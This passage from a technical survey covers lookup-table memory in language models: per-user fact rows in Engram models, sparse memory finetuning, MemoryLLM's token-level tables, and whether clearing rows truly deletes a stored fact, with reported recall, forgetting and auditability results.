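Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, adds private facts instead of correcting public ones. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, trained four small Engram models with 178 million to 1.22 billion weights. To store "My doctor is Patel", the method finds the roughly 16 rows that the model reads at the end of "My doctor is" and computes new values for them that make "Patel" the likely next word. The server swaps in a user's rows for each request and restores the originals afterwards. A hundred facts take up about 88 KB.

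The new values also open the gate. In tests with 16 facts, the gate rose from 0.02 to 0.99 at the end of the phrase and stayed near 0.04 elsewhere. The model's vectors at all other positions did not change, presumably because the phrase came at the end of the text. In a longer text, attention could carry information from the changed vector to later tokens, as it did from "Ada" to "said" and "she" in the first section.

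When Li wrote the facts into an early layer's table instead of a later one, recall fell from perfect to about a quarter. So the best layer for training a table, which was the second in Cheng and colleagues' tests, may be a poor one for edits.

Recall falls as one user's facts accumulate. The model with 339 million weights ranked the right word first for 68% of facts when 100 were stored and 35% when 1,000 were stored. When each fact had its own rows, recall stayed at 98% or above up to 1,000 facts. Li attributes the drop to interference between facts when the method computes all their rows together in a fixed number of steps, and rules out hash collisions as the cause.

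The lookup also depends on exact wording. To handle rephrased questions, Li stored each fact under every expected phrasing, which gave 96.9% recall on 16 facts. Retrieving the facts as text gave at most 75.0% on the same questions, but was nearly perfect when the question matched the stored phrase.

Chaining facts is even harder. For example, the model has to answer where the doctor works when "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" are both stored. It got 90.6% of such questions right when they happened to end in the second fact's phrase, and 12.9% otherwise. This fits EngramEdit's result that the model could combine edited facts mainly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

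### Rows compared with a global weight edit

The usual way to put a user's facts into a model's weights is LoRA, which trains a small correction to many of the weight matrices. Li trained one for each of 20 synthetic users and measured the prediction error on unrelated text. LoRA raised the error by 1.784 bits per byte, from about 0.73, while changing rows raised it by 0.00005. From this comparison, Li claims that changing rows does about 33,000 times less damage.

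That ratio overstates the practical difference because it comes from a small model with no instruction training and 1,500 training steps per fact. In four instruction-trained models with three to eight billion weights, LoRA improved average accuracy on questions that require reasoning about the user's facts, and made it worse for at most 20% of users. The basic contrast still seems sound, because a LoRA changes the computation for every token, while a row affects only text that triggers its lookup.

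With changed rows alone, the model answered only 23% of such indirect questions correctly. Li therefore added one LoRA, shared by all users and trained on other people's facts, to teach the model to reason from such facts. The changed rows and shared LoRA together averaged 41% over three runs, compared with 7% for a separate LoRA per user. The shared LoRA also raised the error on unrelated text, by 0.386 bits per byte in one run.

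An auditor can partly read these rows. They can identify the phrase from the addresses by trying likely candidates, since few other phrases would lead to all 16 rows. The content is harder to read. With Li's simplest method, the rows' output has a cosine of 0.59 with the vector for the right answer, where 1 means the same direction. The methods with better recall produce rows that are less directly readable, with cosines of only 0.16 to 0.18. Unrelated vectors of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so an auditor might still find the answer by comparing the output with every word in the vocabulary.

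### Sparse memory finetuning

In Meta's memory layers, the address depends on context, so a developer can't calculate in advance which rows a fact will use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, instead run the model on the new fact and see which rows it reads. Many of those rows also serve general purposes such as grammar. To avoid changing them, the method scores each row $i$ by

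$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ counts how often the new batch of text reads row $i$, and $b(i)$ counts how many of $|B|=1{,}000$ sampled background batches of ordinary text read it. Suppose the new batch makes 10,000 row reads, counting repeats. A row that it reads 200 times and 900 background batches read scores 0.002. A row that it reads only 40 times but only 3 background batches read scores 0.022, so it ranks higher. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring rows out of a million.

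The researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts one after another to models with about 1.3 billion weights, then tested them on questions from a different set. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, for the same amount of learning. The sparse method used a different optimiser in this comparison, but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one. Ranking rows only by how often the model reads them while processing the new text caused more forgetting, which supports the idea that shared rows are the problem. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished training and also reports little forgetting.

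An auditor could use a record of the changed rows to find where training wrote something, but could not assume that those rows contain only the new fact, because they already held other content when training began.

### MemoryLLM: a table entry for every token

An ordinary feed-forward layer is hard to tabulate because its input mixes information from the whole preceding text. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed that context. In their design, every feed-forward layer receives only the current token's original embedding, while attention works as usual. If $x_0$ is the embedding and $X_L$ the residual stream at layer $L$,

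$$X_{L+1}=X_L+\text{Attention}(X_L)+\text{FFN}_L(x_0)$$

The feed-forward output for "penicillin" is therefore the same in every text, so a developer can compute each vocabulary token's output once and look it up afterwards. This saves computation but takes more storage. For the largest model, with 24 layers, 2,048 numbers per vector and 128,256 tokens, the full table needs about 12.6 GB at 16 bits, compared with 1.6 GB for the feed-forward weights it replaces. The table can be stored outside the GPU, and the server can keep only the entries for common tokens in faster memory.

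Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple treated each feed-forward layer as a set of memory cells and recorded how strongly each token uses each cell. Tokens with similar patterns formed groups that people could recognise, such as punctuation, personal names and places. The researchers suggest that this could help with editing knowledge or suppressing toxic output, but they report no such edits. Knowing that "Paris" uses much the same cells as other place names does not by itself show what the model has stored about Paris.

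They also scaled down the feed-forward output to see which tasks depend on it. Halving it reduced accuracy by 70% in relative terms on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, and by 39% on easy science questions, but by only 1 to 11% on four tests they classify as reasoning. One of these, Winogrande, offers two options, and the unmodified model scored 52% on it, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

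MemoryLLM predicts text substantially less accurately than a conventional model. On web text, a conventional model with 737 million weights had a perplexity of 19.7, compared with 22.1 for a MemoryLLM of the same size and 20.9 for one with 1.2 billion weights. Flex-MemoryLLM, a compromise, gives three eighths of the feed-forward weights access to context again, and comes close to the conventional model's perplexity at the largest size. The remaining five eighths can still be converted into a lookup table, but an auditor has to examine the three eighths that use context by the usual methods.

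Google's small Gemma 4 models use a related design in deployed software. Their per-layer embeddings give each layer its own table with a vector for every token, and a device can keep these tables outside its fastest memory. The tables supplement ordinary feed-forward layers, so most of the model is still as hard to read as one without them.

A table with one entry per token also can't hold a fact that is true only of a combination of tokens. For example, "Diana, Princess of Wales" spans several tokens, each of which occurs in many other names. In MemoryLLM, the model must therefore assemble such facts partly through attention.

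### What a log of row reads leaves out

An operator of an Engram model can log every row the model reads, but each row serves many phrases. V4.1-Flash has about 600 possible two-token phrases for every row in a table, and some 60 million possible three-token phrases. Most never occur in real text, but every phrase that does occur has shaped its row. Changing a row and observing the output for one phrase reveals part of the row's effect, but doesn't provide a list of its contents.

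A row may also have no real influence. According to *Think Twice*, the unused tables in Metis-1.6 never changed the residual stream by more than 0.85% of its size. The model still read 16 rows for every token, and a log would have recorded each of them. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that every version of an image generator with Engram scored worse on image quality than the generator without it. Further tests, including training with fixed random noise in place of the learned table, suggest that Engram acted mainly as an extra pathway and that the table's contents added only a small refinement. The experiments that switched off the tables in language models clearly showed that those models use them for facts. But an auditor needs the gate values and an intervention on the rows to establish that a particular lookup mattered.

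### Does clearing the rows delete the fact?

The closest published test works in the opposite direction, by undoing edits. After making 2,000 edits with EngramEdit, Cai and colleagues switched off the row changes for one fact at a time, an average of fewer than five changes per fact. Of the 5,850 prompts for which the model had preferred the new answer, 5,228 went back to the old one. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes did not cause this for any prompt. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the edited rows. It also means that the old fact was still in the model after the edit, and that anyone who can remove the edit can recover it.

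This is because EngramEdit's correction for one exact phrase can suppress a fact precisely, but it leaves the original table intact. Clearing the original rows would permanently remove their content, but it would also damage what is stored for every other phrase that shares them.

A model can still recall many facts without its lookup tables. V4.1-Flash kept nearly half of its PopQA score when researchers switched its tables off. An operator who clears the rows for one person's name therefore can't assume that facts about that person were stored only in those rows.

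No published experiment seems to have deleted a fact from a trained lookup table and then checked whether the rest of the model still held it. *Kathleen Remembers* ran a similar check on a much simpler memory, built while the model reads. After subtracting a fact, it queried the memory alone and got the right answer 3.5% of the time, about the rate of guessing. This rules out the possibility that the fact was still in the memory but outweighed by something else. A check on an Engram table would also have to cover the model's other weights.

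Studies of ordinary weights suggest two additions to a deletion test. The test should include questions that take several steps, because *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often work it out from related facts. The test should also be repeated after later changes to the model. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small Qwen model raised the prediction error on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91, but removing two unrelated facts afterwards lowered it to 4.85. If the answer is a single token, the later removals raised its probability from about 0.01% to 0.8%, which is far from full recall but enough to make the original test result out of date.

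Li's system deletes a user's facts more cleanly than any of these, because the facts never enter the pretrained weights. Discarding the user's rows restores the original model exactly. The operator still has to delete the text it computed the rows from and any KV cache saved while they were active. If the user's facts were used to train the shared LoRA, that LoRA may hold a copy too.
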